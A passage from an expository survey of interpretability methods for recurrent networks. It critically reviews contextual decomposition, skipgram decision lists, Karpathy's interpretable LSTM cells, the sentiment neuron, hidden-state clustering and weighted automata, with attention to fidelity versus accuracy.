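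The two can differ a lot. Suppose an LSTM has one hidden unit, with an output gate and output weight of 1. The first character sets the memory to 1. At the second character, the forget gate halves this to 0.5 and the character adds 0.5, so the memory is 1 again and the output is $\tanh 1$, or 0.76. The table gives the logarithms of the factors, which are added instead of multiplied.

| Method | First character | Second character | Sum |
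|---|---|---|---|
| Change in $\tanh c$ at each step | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Cell decomposition in reverse order | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Average of the two orders | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.76 |

Each character supplied half of the final memory, but only the average gives them equal credit. The scores in all four rows add up exactly, so the correct sum is no reason to prefer any of them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the same point about using the sum to test faithfulness, since methods designed to produce the correct sum pass trivially.

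### A classifier made of phrases

To turn scores into rules, Murdoch and Szlam looked for phrases that consistently favoured one class. They collected runs of words whose factors were all above 1.1, multiplied the factors within each phrase, and averaged the product over every occurrence of the phrase. The phrase's score is this average for one class divided by the average for the other. Their classifier checks the phrases from highest score to lowest and predicts the class favoured by the first one it finds in the text.

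They tested it on Yelp reviews, film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and WikiMovies, a set of questions about films. For comparison, they also built classifiers from gradients, which measure how sensitive the network is to small changes in each word.

| Accuracy | LSTM | Cell decomposition | Change in $\tanh c$ | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 95.3% | 86.5% | 81.2% | 65.0% |
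| Stanford | 87.3% | 76.2% | 77.4% | 68.0% |
| WikiMovies | 80.1% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 57.4% |

Murdoch and Szlam describe the classifier as an approximation of the LSTM, but these figures are accuracies, not fidelities. Because there are only two possible answers, the Yelp figures for cell decomposition are consistent with any fidelity from 82% to 91%, and the Stanford figures with any from 64% to 89%.

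Some of the phrase list's errors occur because a single phrase decides the classification. For example, the list treats "mess" as negative, so it misclassified a review that called a film a gorgeous, mind-blowing mess. The LSTM, which can combine "mess" with the rest of the sentence, classified the review correctly.

### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, score a whole phrase at once. Their method, contextual decomposition, splits the hidden state at every step into a part due to the chosen phrase and a remainder:

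$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$$

(This $\beta$ is a vector, unlike the factors above.) The phrase's score for class $k$ is $W_k \beta_T$. Any effect that involves both the phrase and other items belongs to the remainder, $\gamma$.

The method makes this division inside the gates. The values of $i_t$ and $g_t$ each depend on the current item, the phrase part of the previous hidden state, the remainder of that state, and a bias. If we can write each value as a sum of four shares, one from each source, then $i_t \odot g_t$ expands into 16 products. When the current item is in the phrase, the eight products that involve only the phrase, or the phrase and one bias, go to the phrase part. The other eight go to the remainder: the seven that involve the previous remainder, and the product of the two biases.

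The approximation comes from writing these nonlinear values as sums of shares. Murdoch and colleagues add the inputs one at a time in every possible order, and average the change that each input makes. For two inputs to a tanh, the share of $y_1$ is

$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(y_1) + \tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big)$$

The shares always add up to the right total, but each depends on the other input. If $y_1$ is 1, its share is 0.76 when $y_2$ is 0 but 0.40 when $y_2$ is 2. So the part supposedly due to the phrase alone still depends on its context. Murdoch and colleagues do not split the output gate, because they found that splitting it did not improve their results, and this adds to the dependence. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) calls the method an approximation that cannot compute a word's exact effect, and warns of a further error in how it divides credit between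 a phrase and its interactions.

The scores from contextual decomposition look sensible on sentiment. In the negative phrase "used to be my favorite", the method scored "my favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative, which four other methods failed to do. Its scores for single words in the Stanford reviews correlated at 0.76 with the weights of a logistic regression trained on the same task. But the logistic regression does not use word order, so an LSTM that used word order well ought to differ from it.

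### Character patterns in Finnish, Spanish and Swedish

*Explaining Character-Aware Neural Networks for Word-Level Prediction* (Godin, Demuynck and colleagues, 2018) applies contextual decomposition to networks that process a single word letter by letter and predict its grammatical features, such as number, gender and tense. The input included no surrounding words, so the predictions had to be based on spelling.

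One design was a bidirectional LSTM, in which one LSTM reads the word forwards and another reads it backwards. Each had 100 hidden units, and a final layer combined their last hidden states. The other design was a convolutional network, which is not recurrent. It slides 525 filters along the word, each spanning one to six characters, and keeps each filter's strongest response. Godin and colleagues extended contextual decomposition to this design. A filter's weighted sum splits exactly between characters, and they divided the output of the nonlinearity that follows by averaging over orders, as before.

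They trained both designs on about 54,000 Finnish, 63,000 Spanish and 16,000 Swedish words. The table gives the average accuracy over all features, with a baseline that always predicts the most common value.

| | Finnish | Spanish | Swedish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common value | 82.2% | 72.4% | 69.8% |
| Convolutional network | 94.8% | 88.9% | 90.1% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 95.1% | 89.3% | 89.5% |

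To check the patterns, Godin and colleagues used words that Silfverberg and Hulden had segmented by hand. In the Spanish *económicas*, for example, *a* marks the feminine and *s* the plural. The test covered 278 pairs of a word and a feature for Finnish, 340 for Spanish and 137 for Swedish. For each pair, they scored every set of characters with the same length as the marked segment by how much it contributed to the correct answer. They then checked whether the marked segment was among the highest-scoring sets. They did this once with only adjacent characters as candidates and once with any characters in the word.

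With adjacent characters, the marked segment was among the top two in 76–93% of pairs, depending on the language and network. With any characters, it was among the top two in more than 67% of pairs for Spanish and Swedish and more than 50% for Finnish.

In the Swedish word *kronor*, for example, the plural of the currency *krona*, the segmentation marks *or* as the plural ending. Guessing would put *or* in the top two 40% of the time in the easier test, which uses only the word's five adjacent pairs of letters, and 13% of the time in the harder one, which uses all 15 pairs. For the convolutional network, *o* and the final *r* scored highest of all 15 pairs. For the LSTM, *or* came second to *k* and the final *r*, which Godin and colleagues interpret as an interaction between the stem and the ending. If only the top pair counts, the LSTM therefore fails the harder test but passes the easier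 one, because *k* and the final *r* are not adjacent.

Some of the disagreements make linguistic sense. The Swedish ending *na* appears only after certain plural endings, and both networks used it as evidence of the plural. In Spanish, both networks picked up *ad* as a feminine ending, as in *ciudad* (city), although the usual feminine ending is *a*. Both networks gave the right answer for the Finnish *olivat* (were), but only the convolutional network gave its highest score to *i*, which marks the past tense. The LSTM scored *v* highest.

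The scores can also show conflicting evidence. *Gusta*, a form of the Spanish verb for "to like", ends in *a* but has no gender. In the convolutional network, the ending *a* favoured the feminine, while the stem *gust* counted against it, and the network correctly predicted no gender. Godin and colleagues suggest that the network generally avoids labelling such words feminine by finding enough negative evidence. Among non-feminine words ending in *a*, they compared 199 that the network classified as not feminine with 44 that it mistook for feminine. The positive scores did not differ between the groups, and the difference in the negative scores was not significant at the usual level (p = 0.07), so the explanation remains tentative.

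### What agreement with linguists shows

A linguist's segmentation describes Swedish or Spanish, not the network. Extracted patterns that agree with it are plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, but a faithful account of a network that used odd cues would score badly. When contextual decomposition highlights the *v* in *olivat*, the LSTM may have relied on that letter, or the method may have highlighted the wrong one, and we can't tell which from the segmentation.

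Agreement with the segmentations is still some evidence about the network. The networks were much more accurate than the baseline, so they must have used informative letters, and in these languages the endings carry much of the information. But any method that favoured the ends of words would also agree with them fairly often. Always choosing the last letters would find *or* in *kronor* and *s* in *económicas* without examining a network. The agreement rates need comparing with that rule as well as with guessing.

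Godin and colleagues came closer to testing faithfulness in a separate experiment with the convolutional network. They added an artificial character to the start of Spanish words and varied how reliably it indicated the singular. When it was perfectly reliable, it had the highest score in every singular word they tested. As they made it less reliable, the real ending began to score highest instead, and when the artificial character carried no information, the scores shifted to other characters. Because they controlled which cue was useful, the result does not depend on a linguist's opinion. They did not run this experiment on the LSTM, where the gates make the approximation more complicated.

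A direct test for the LSTM would be to change letters and run the network again. If *k* and the final *r* matter most in *kronor*, replacing them should lower the logit for the plural more than replacing *o* and *r*. The test would need many replacements, since any one might introduce a new cue. Contextual decomposition puts interactions with the other letters in the remainder, so its scores need not match these changes exactly. But if the ranking regularly failed to predict which replacement had the larger effect, the scores would be of little use as rules.

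### Tests with known answers

In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) tested contextual decomposition on LSTMs for which they knew the correct scores. Each LSTM had one hidden unit and read a sequence containing two marked numbers. Fifty learned to add the two numbers, and fifty learned to subtract the second from the first. All were almost perfectly accurate. In subtraction, the scores should rise with the first number and fall with the second, and the rest of the sequence should score zero.

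| Task and method | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Share of total score on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, contextual decomposition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99.9% |
| Subtraction, contextual decomposition | −0.26 | −0.50 | 49% |
| Subtraction, occlusion | 0.99 | −0.69 | 25% |
| Subtraction, gradient × input | 0.98 | −0.99 | 98% |

Occlusion replaces an input with zeros and records the change in the output. Gradient × input multiplies each input by the output's sensitivity to it. Subtraction, unlike addition, depends on the order of the numbers, so the LSTM must use its gates to track which came first. Arras and colleagues suspect that contextual decomposition failed because the gates were nearly fully open or closed, and splitting them into shares is inaccurate in those states.

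This is a serious problem for the character taggers, since spelling also depends on order, but it does not show that the method fails on every LSTM. Arras and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring words from film reviews that an LSTM had classified correctly. After subtracting the drop in accuracy caused by random deletions, the drop with contextual decomposition was 92% as large as the drop with occlusion. The method may therefore find the influential inputs in a large network even if its exact scores are wrong.

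The way a network computes its answers also affects which methods work. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the weights of LSTMs by hand, so that their workings were known. Two of the LSTMs accepted exactly the same strings, those containing *a* followed later by *b*, or one of three other such pairs. One counted letters, and the other simulated a finite automaton. Hao repeatedly removed the highest-scoring letter until no pair remained. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one, required removing 47.5% of the string for the counting LSTM, close to the optimum of 42.7%, and 94.9% for the automaton LSTM, about the same as random removal.

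Each of the five methods Hao tested failed in at least one case. Hao did not test contextual decomposition but suggests testing it in the same way. Occlusion failed in the automaton LSTM because an input of zeros returned the network to its start state, so the scores described what would happen if the network forgot everything before that point. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) would exclude this kind of test, because its definition of faithfulness requires scores to predict the effects of interventions that the model was trained to handle. For a character network, that definition favours replacing a letter with another letter over replacing it with zeros.

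Other work from 2026 gives little reason to trust a method because it passed one test. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that three criteria of faithfulness can rank the same explanations differently. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, the averages over orders that contextual decomposition also approximates. The test changed the strength of 116 of a model's internal features and measured the effects. For a linear classifier, SHAP scores had a correlation of 0.26 with a feature's importance but did not predict the direction of its effect (correlation −0.05). The test did not use character-level LSTMs, so the result is only indirect evidence about contextual decomposition, but contextual decomposition showed the same weakness in the subtraction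 test, where it often got the sign wrong.

### Decision lists of skipgrams

A list of scored patterns does not specify how the patterns combine. In *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists*, Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2020) learned rules that combine them and measured how well the rules reproduced the network's answers. A skipgram is a sequence of items that may have gaps between them. Theirs contained one to four words and could skip up to two.

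The method scores each word in a text by gradient × input and each skipgram by the average score of its words. It keeps the 5,000 most important skipgrams in the training texts and reduces each score to one of five levels, from strongly negative to strongly positive, with zero for an absent skipgram. A standard rule learner then uses these levels to predict the LSTM's answers, producing a decision list, which is a series of if-then rules.

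For one test, they assembled medical texts from real sentences and labelled them by a known rule. A text was "septic" if it mentioned an infection and at least two signs of inflammation, none of them negated. They trained four LSTMs of different sizes on these texts. As a baseline, they learned rules from the presence or absence of common skipgrams, without the network's scores. They measured fidelity with macro F1, which gives both classes equal weight and is 100% for perfect agreement.

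| Hidden units, word-vector size | Fidelity with scores | Number of rules | Fidelity without scores | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | 98.9% | 32 | 75.7% | 63 |
| 100, 50 | 99.5% | 13 | 77.7% | 60 |
| 50, 100 | 99.97% | 2 | 83.2% | 26 |
| 50, 50 | 98.2% | 49 | 84.3% | 46 |

Some of the rules resemble the true one. One predicts sepsis if "infection", "hyperglycemia" and "altered" (from "altered mental status") all have strongly positive scores and phrases such as "no infection" are absent. It matched the network's output on all 17,466 training texts it covered. However, rules based on single words were about as faithful as those based on skipgrams. Sushil and colleagues prefer skipgrams because phrases such as "no infection" make the rules easier to understand, which is an argument about plausibility.

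On real data, fidelity was 97.9% for an LSTM that identified sepsis from hospital discharge notes, many of which named the diagnosis. It was only 77.3% for an LSTM that used other notes, even with 196 rules, and 80.2% for film reviews.

These fidelities are hard to compare with those of other readouts, because the rules need the network's own gradients as input and so can't be applied to a new text without running the network first. The scores also measure importance for whichever class the network predicted, so their signs alone could reveal the prediction. A word that favours sepsis will tend to have a positive score when the network predicts sepsis and a negative one when it does not. This may explain how two rules reproduced an LSTM's answers almost perfectly even though the true rule involves an infection and any two of several symptoms. Calculating every score for the same class, whatever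 the network predicted, would remove this clue and show how much of the fidelity remains.

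## Clusters and single units in networks trained on running text

Running text has no correct automaton to compare with a network, and a complete table of scored character patterns would be too long to read. Researchers have therefore looked for single units, or clusters of similar hidden states, that correspond to something recognisable in the text.

### Cells that follow quotations and lines

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained Elman networks, GRUs and LSTMs on two texts, an English translation of *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) and the source code of the Linux kernel (about 6.2 million). The networks had one to three layers, and each layer above the first took the hidden states of the layer below as input. To see what an LSTM stored, they chose a single memory cell (one entry of the memory vector) and coloured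 each character of the text by the cell's value.

Some cells were easy to interpret. One cell's value was high at the start of each line and fell slowly until the line ended. Others switched on inside quotations, inside comments, or inside the brackets after an *if* in code. Another grew stronger as the code became more deeply indented.

Karpathy and colleagues show several such cells but do not report how many of the network's hundreds of cells they could interpret. They also give no numerical criterion for calling a cell a quotation detector, such as the share of characters it classifies correctly.

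The quotation cell stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters, although training passed errors back through only 100. This observation is an informal version of the test on longer strings. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell developed on shorter quotations and then generalised. They also found cells whose forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, which would help those cells retain information. But unless later characters kept renewing a cell's value, a gate held at 0.9 would leave almost none of it after 230 characters, and retaining half would take a gate of about 0.997.

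The description "on inside quotations" also doesn't determine which rule the cell follows. If a text opens and closes quotations with the same character, the cell might flip at every quotation mark, like an automaton that tracks whether the number of marks so far is odd or even. It might instead switch on when a mark follows a space and off when a mark follows punctuation. Both rules fit correctly printed text, but if we insert a stray quotation mark after a comma outside a quotation, the first rule turns the cell on and the second leaves it off. Karpathy and colleagues did not search for such counterexamples or intervene on the cells.

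### Comparison with n-gram models

They did test whether the networks use distant characters at all. An n-gram model predicts the next character from a fixed number of preceding ones, using counts from the training text, so it cannot remember anything further back. The table gives the errors on held-out text in bits per character. (I.e. the published losses, which appear to use natural logarithms, converted to bits.)

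| Model | *War and Peace* | Linux code |
|---|---|---|
| n-gram, 1 preceding character | 3.46 | 3.90 |
| n-gram, 3 | 2.19 | 2.08 |
| n-gram, 5 | 1.78 | 1.58 |
| n-gram, 9 | 1.72 | 1.35 |
| n-gram, 20 | 1.72 | 1.28 |
| Best LSTM | 1.56 | 1.21 |

The LSTM's lead over the 20-character model is only weak evidence of a longer memory, as Karpathy and colleagues acknowledge. On *War and Peace*, the n-gram models stop improving after about seven characters, presumably because longer strings rarely recur. An LSTM could therefore beat them by generalising better from the same few characters.

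The results for particular characters are more convincing. The LSTM had a clear advantage on the carriage return, which ends a line of *War and Peace* about every 70 characters, and on the brackets and whitespace that organise the code. On closing braces, its lead was small when the matching opening brace was at most 20 characters back, and grew as the distance increased to about 60. Beyond that, the lead declined slowly according to the 2015 version of the paper, but stayed roughly constant according to the workshop version (Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei, 2016).

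The LSTM must therefore use some information from more than 20 characters back. It may not be counting braces, because indentation also indicates how deeply the code is nested. These results also don't show which cells hold the information. If the line-length cell is responsible for predicting carriage returns, copying its value from the 10th character of one line into the 60th character of another should make the network predict the end of the line about 50 characters later than before.

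Karpathy and colleagues also compared the LSTM's predictions directly with those of small networks that see only the last few characters. They used the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for probabilities $p$ and $q$ is

$$\sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i} + \sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

This measure is zero only if the two models give every character the same probability, so it measures fidelity rather than accuracy. Early in training, the LSTM's predictions on held-out text were closest to those of the network that sees one character, and later they were closest to those of the networks that see two, three and four. A table of short patterns may therefore describe an LSTM reasonably well early in training but poorly later.

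Even in a fully trained LSTM, the long-range cells may explain only a small part of its performance. Karpathy and colleagues counted an error whenever the LSTM gave the correct character a probability below one half. On *War and Peace*, their best LSTM made about 140,000 errors and a much smaller one made 184,000. Of the 44,000 errors the larger network avoided, about 36,000 were on characters that an n-gram model with at most nine characters could predict. Most of the larger network's improvement therefore came from short patterns, which none of the highlighted cells represents.

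### Information that a network stores but does not use

A unit that correlates perfectly with a pattern may have no effect on the output. Suppose two hidden units, $h_1$ and $h_2$, are both 1 inside a quotation and 0 outside it, and the logit of a quotation mark is $4h_2$. Both units look like quotation detectors, but setting $h_1$ to 0 does not change the logit.

Switching off one unit at a time can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose a unit in the next layer computes $\tanh(5h_1 + 5h_2)$, which is almost exactly 1 inside a quotation. If we set either $h_1$ or $h_2$ to 0, the value is still 0.9999, so neither unit seems to matter. If we set both to 0, the value falls to 0, which shows that the network does use the information and that each unit carries a copy of it.

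A unit may also respond to something that often occurs with the pattern, rather than to the pattern itself. Quotations in a novel contain more questions and more uses of "I" and "you" than the narration does, so a unit that responds to conversational language will often be active inside quotations. Testing the unit on quoted text that is not conversational, such as a passage from an official letter, would help to show whether it responds to quotation or to conversational language.

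Clusters have the same problem, so they too need testing by intervention.

### The sentiment neuron

The most famous single unit in a character-level network is the "sentiment neuron". Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found it in a 4,096-unit multiplicative LSTM, a variant in which each character selects its own transition between hidden states. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, the network trained for a month on 82 million Amazon reviews, only to predict the next character.

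The researchers then trained a linear classifier on the 4,096 hidden values to separate positive from negative reviews. They used L1 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and noticed that the classifier relied on surprisingly few units. One of these units had mostly high values after one class of film review and mostly low values after the other, with a clear gap between the two groups. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, against 92.88% for a classifier with all 4,096 units.

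The small difference shows that the other units add little once we have the sentiment neuron. They could still contain much of the same information, so Radford and colleagues' suggestion that this one number contains almost everything the network retains about sentiment does not follow. L1 regularisation would hide such duplicates. If one unit varies between −1 and 1 and a weaker copy varies between −0.5 and 0.5, the classifier needs a weight of 4 on the first or 8 on the second for the same effect. The penalty is smaller for the weight of 4, so the classifier uses the first unit and gives the copy a weight of zero.

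Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, found that information about sentiment was spread across many units. Removing the sentiment neuron from the classifier's input barely reduced accuracy and sometimes improved it. A classifier that used 100 randomly chosen units did better than one that used the sentiment neuron.

These experiments show that a sentiment classifier can work without the unit, but the network does not use that classifier to predict characters, so it may still depend on the unit. To test this, we could hold the unit at its average value while the network reads held-out reviews and measure how much the network's predictions change, especially before words such as "great" and "terrible".

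Fixing the unit at +1 while the network generates text makes the text positive, and fixing it at −1 makes the text negative. *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) attributes this method to *Learning to Generate Reviews*. The intervention goes further than anything Karpathy and colleagues did with their cells, and it shows that the unit can affect what the network writes. But the unit's normal values lie strictly between −1 and 1, so the method holds it at an extreme that it never quite reaches by itself. A strong effect there does not show how much the unit contributes at its usual values, when other units also carry information about sentiment.

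The label "sentiment of the review" is also slightly wrong. Radford and colleagues describe the unit as an estimate of local sentiment that changes as the review goes on. Donnelly and Roegiest used adversarial examples and found that the final hidden state is particularly sensitive to the end of the text. A long complaint with a cheerful last sentence might therefore produce a high value, contradicting the rule that a high value means a positive review.

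Of the four tests, researchers have applied evaluation on held-out texts, an intervention and something close to a search for counterexamples to the sentiment neuron. However, the classification scores measure how accurately the unit predicts human labels, which the network was never trained to do.

### State diagrams of a primary-school reader

Clustering whole hidden states avoids having to choose a single unit. In an early example based on real sentences, Schellhammer and colleagues extracted automata with 6 to 22 states from their network of word categories and drew a diagram of the one with eight. Their text had only 106 sentences and 643 categories, including the marks between sentences.

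In this diagram, three different states follow a noun. The nouns that lead to them have average word positions of 3.1, 5.7 and 6.5 in the sentence. The last of these states usually predicts the end of the sentence, and is right 87% of the time. The diagram suggests that the network distinguishes early nouns from late ones, which is sensible when sentences are short. But the averages could differ because different words tend to come before early and late nouns, even if the network doesn't track position.

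An n-gram model is a useful comparison here too:

| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Last category only | 48% |
| Last two categories | 62% |
| Last three categories | 72% |
| Last four categories | 76% |
| Elman network, nine hidden units | 69% |
| Automaton, 18 states | 60% |

The automaton did slightly worse than a table of the last two categories, although it had 62 transitions and the table had only 42 rules. Schellhammer and colleagues prefer the automaton because it is easier to understand. They also found that removing the rare transitions from a ten-state automaton reduced the number of transitions from 45 to 23 but lowered accuracy only from 53% to 51%.

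They ran none of the four tests. Every score in the table comes from the text they used to train the network and build the automata, and they did not measure how often the automaton agreed with the network. The scores of the longer n-gram models partly reflect memorisation, since 43 of the 62 distinct sentence patterns occurred only once.

### Clusters at word boundaries

In *Interpreting Word-Level Hidden State Behaviour of Character-Level LSTM Language Models*, Hiebert, Peterson and colleagues (2018) used HDBSCAN to cluster the hidden states of an LSTM trained on *War and Peace*. The LSTM had three layers of 512 units and an error of 1.66 bits per character on held-out text. HDBSCAN groups points that lie in dense regions of any shape. Unlike k-means, it does not need the number of clusters in advance, and it can leave some points unassigned.

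They first clustered the top layer's hidden states at 50,000 consecutive characters and found 67 clusters. Since they were particularly interested in what the network knows about words, they then clustered only the hidden states at spaces and line breaks, from a passage of 250,000 characters. This gave 70 clusters. These are some examples from both sets:

| Where the hidden states occur | Examples |
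|---|---|
| At a letter that often comes before *h* | the *t* of "with", the *c* of "which" |
| At the second letter of a word that begins with *e* | "explains", "everything", "elderly" |
| At the space after certain pronouns | "he", "she", "who", occasionally "why" |
| At the space after a verb of speaking | "asked", "replied", "continued" |
| At the space after a modal verb or a similar word | "will", "could", "can't", "just" |

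Hiebert and colleagues chose word-level examples that were interesting rather than typical. Of the clusters at word boundaries, 71% either contained only one or two different words (one contained only "the") or simply depended on the preceding punctuation.

To measure how well the clusters matched parts of speech, they labelled the words with an automatic part-of-speech tagger. The modal-verb cluster contained 89.9% of all the modal verbs that were followed by whitespace. Every word in the cluster of speaking verbs was a past-tense verb, but the cluster contained only 4.5% of the past-tense verbs in the text. Its words always followed the end of a quotation, so "verb of speaking after a quotation" describes the cluster better than "past-tense verb".

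Many of the clusters could probably have formed without training, because even an untrained network groups hidden states by recent characters. The last two letters, counting the preceding space, are enough to identify the second letter of a word that begins with *e*. The speaking verbs are better evidence of learning. "Replied" and "cried" have similar endings, but so do many verbs that don't follow quotations, and the closing quotation mark is several characters back. Hiebert and colleagues did not cluster the hidden states of an untrained network for comparison.

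They do not report how many hidden states HDBSCAN left unclustered. Their settings required at least 100 points per cluster, so the first 67 clusters must have covered at least 6,700 of the 50,000 characters, or 13%. The share may be much higher, but a readout based on the clusters would need another rule for the unclustered characters.

Hiebert and colleagues also averaged the hidden states after each word and looked for words with similar averages. The nearest neighbours of "loved" included "liked", and those of "soldier" included "officer". The verb "deck" occurs only once, yet its nearest neighbours were "delve", "dwell", "descry", "deny" and "decide", all verbs. They conclude that the network inferred the part of speech from a single context, where "deck" follows "do not". But the hidden state after "deck" may still contain traces of "do not", which often comes before other verbs too.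 Plate raised the same difficulty about Elman's averages. Replacing "deck" with an invented word in the same sentence would show how much of the similarity comes from the context.

Hiebert and colleagues did not run any of the four tests. They took the clusters from the training text and judged them by whether they made grammatical sense, which measures plausibility. They did not use the clusters to make predictions, and they did not swap hidden states between clusters.

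### Hidden Markov models

Krakovna and Doshi-Velez (2016) fitted a hidden Markov model to the states of a character-level LSTM, and the fitted model yields predictions. Hiebert and colleagues note that Krakovna and Doshi-Velez also used ten k-means clusters to visualise a hybrid of the two models. Those clusters describe the hybrid, not an ordinary LSTM.

A hidden Markov model with few states is readable but has limited memory. With ten states, the current state can carry at most $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, of information about the preceding text. Identifying the last character alone can take up to 6.4 bits in a text with 87 different characters, such as Karpathy and colleagues' edition of *War and Peace*. Some loss in prediction is therefore inevitable. Comparing the two models' errors on held-out text measures this loss, but not the hidden Markov model's fidelity.

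### Chunks and grafted states

Recent work on "chunks" includes interventions, which the earlier clustering studies lack, but its small networks are trained on artificial strings instead of running text. In *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) trained a recurrent network with 12 hidden units to predict sequences in which the word ABCD appears between random-length runs of E.

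Their method clusters the values of each hidden unit separately and numbers the clusters. Each hidden state then becomes a string of 12 digits, such as 221103343111 after the letter A. In their sample table, A, B, C and D each have one such string, while E has twelve, perhaps because the network distinguishes different positions in a run of Es. The method then repeatedly joins strings that often occur next to each other, much as some compression programs do. This can turn the four strings for A, B, C and D into a single chunk that represents the whole word.

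The table identified the current letter from the hidden state without error on held-out sequences. This is a weak test of what the network has learned, because the network computes its hidden state partly from the current letter.

In a stronger test, Wu and colleagues replaced the network's hidden state with one from the table, a step they call grafting. Just after the network had read an A, they inserted the hidden state for A, B or C and supplied the letter that follows it (B, C or D). The network then correctly predicted the letter after that (C, D or E). *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* (Wu, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the work, concludes that the chunks have predictable effects on the network's behaviour.

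However, they changed the input along with the hidden state. In these sequences B is always followed by C, C by D and D by E, so a network that ignored its hidden state could give the same answers. Keeping the input the same would be more informative. Another of their networks learned the words AB, ABCD and CDAB, separated by Es. After EAB, the next letter can be C or E, but after ECDAB it should be E. If we copy the hidden state from after ECDA into a run that has received only EA, and then supply B, the network should stop predicting C.

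Wu and colleagues ran a second grafting experiment with a better control. They trained two identical networks on the words ABCD, GHI and JKLMN, and then on the new word ABCDLMN. Whenever one of the networks reached D in the new word, they gave it the hidden state and input it would normally have at K, so that it predicted L next. This network predicted the new sequences better than the one they left alone, while changing only the input did not help. The hidden state therefore affects the prediction. But the researchers chose the state that would produce the right answer, so the result does not show that the network combines old words in this way by itself.

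Wu and colleagues also compared trained and untrained networks, which Hiebert and colleagues had not done. On the sequences with AB, ABCD and CDAB, trained networks had more distinct hidden states and more recurring chunks, as we would expect if training separates identical letters in different contexts. The trained networks had more chunks than the language has words. They suggest that a network may represent one word in several ways, but warn that the extra chunks may instead result from using too many clusters.

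The hidden-state equations for these networks contain no nonlinearity such as tanh, so each letter's contribution to the logits can be calculated exactly, as in the unswitched linear network that Foerster and colleagues tried on Text8. Wu and colleagues could have done this from the weights and checked whether the chunks group together the histories that lead to the same predictions.

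## Weighted automata and transducers extracted from networks trained on language

A weighted automaton gives every string a score or probability, as a language model does, so we can compare its output directly with the network's. Most of the clusters and single units that researchers have found in networks trained on running text make no predictions, so we cannot measure how often they agree with the network.

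### How a weighted automaton scores a string

A DFA is always in exactly one state, whereas a weighted automaton keeps a number for every state. A start vector $\alpha$ sets these numbers, each character $x$ multiplies them by its own matrix $A_x$, and an end vector $\omega$ combines them into a score:

$$f(x_1 x_2 \cdots x_n) = \omega^\top A_{x_n} \cdots A_{x_2} A_{x_1} \alpha$$

For example, this invented automaton has two states and gives probabilities to strings of *a*s and *b*s:

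$$\alpha = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A_a = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.1 \\ 0.4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A_b = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \omega = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 \\ 0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each column of a matrix shows where one state's weight goes. From state 1, an *a* leads back to state 1 with probability 0.2 and to state 2 with probability 0.4, a *b* leads to state 1 with probability 0.3, and the string ends with probability 0.1. On the string *ab*, the state weights go from (1, 0) to (0.2, 0.4) and then to (0.06, 0.2). The score is 0.06 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.086. The string *ba* scores 0.054.

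A probabilistic deterministic finite automaton, or PDFA, is a simpler kind of weighted automaton. Each character leads from a state to exactly one next state, as in a DFA, and each state has its own next-character probabilities. The example is not a PDFA, because *a* leads from state 1 to both states.

### Linear networks and weighted automata

In a second-order network without the sigmoid, each character also multiplies the hidden state by its own matrix. *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (Rabusseau, Li and Precup, 2018) proves that these linear networks and weighted automata can compute exactly the same functions of character strings. A network with $n$ hidden units corresponds to an automaton with $n$ states, and converting one into the other only requires copying the vectors and matrices.

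The input-switched network of Foerster and colleagues also adds a bias for each character, but one extra state that always holds 1 can supply it. Their Text8 network, with 216 hidden units, is therefore a weighted automaton with 217 states and one end vector for each logit. This automaton has perfect fidelity, but it is no easier to understand than the network because it consists of the same weights. Its individual states have no fixed meaning either, because a change of coordinates leaves every output the same, as Rabusseau and colleagues point out.

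The correspondence fails for most nonlinear networks. In a linear network, reading *ab* always multiplies the hidden state by the same matrix, $A_b A_a$. With a tanh at each step, the effect of reading *ab* depends on the hidden state the network starts from, so no single matrix describes it.

We can test whether a weighted automaton can compute a given function by arranging the function's scores in a table called a Hankel matrix. Each row stands for a prefix, each column for a suffix, and each entry is the score of the string formed by joining them. After reading a prefix, an automaton with $n$ states keeps only $n$ numbers, and the final score is a weighted sum of them, with weights that depend only on the suffix. Every row is therefore a weighted sum of at most $n$ linearly independent rows. The number of linearly independent rows is the table's rank, and by a standard theorem, if the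 rank is finite, the smallest weighted automaton for the function has exactly that many states.

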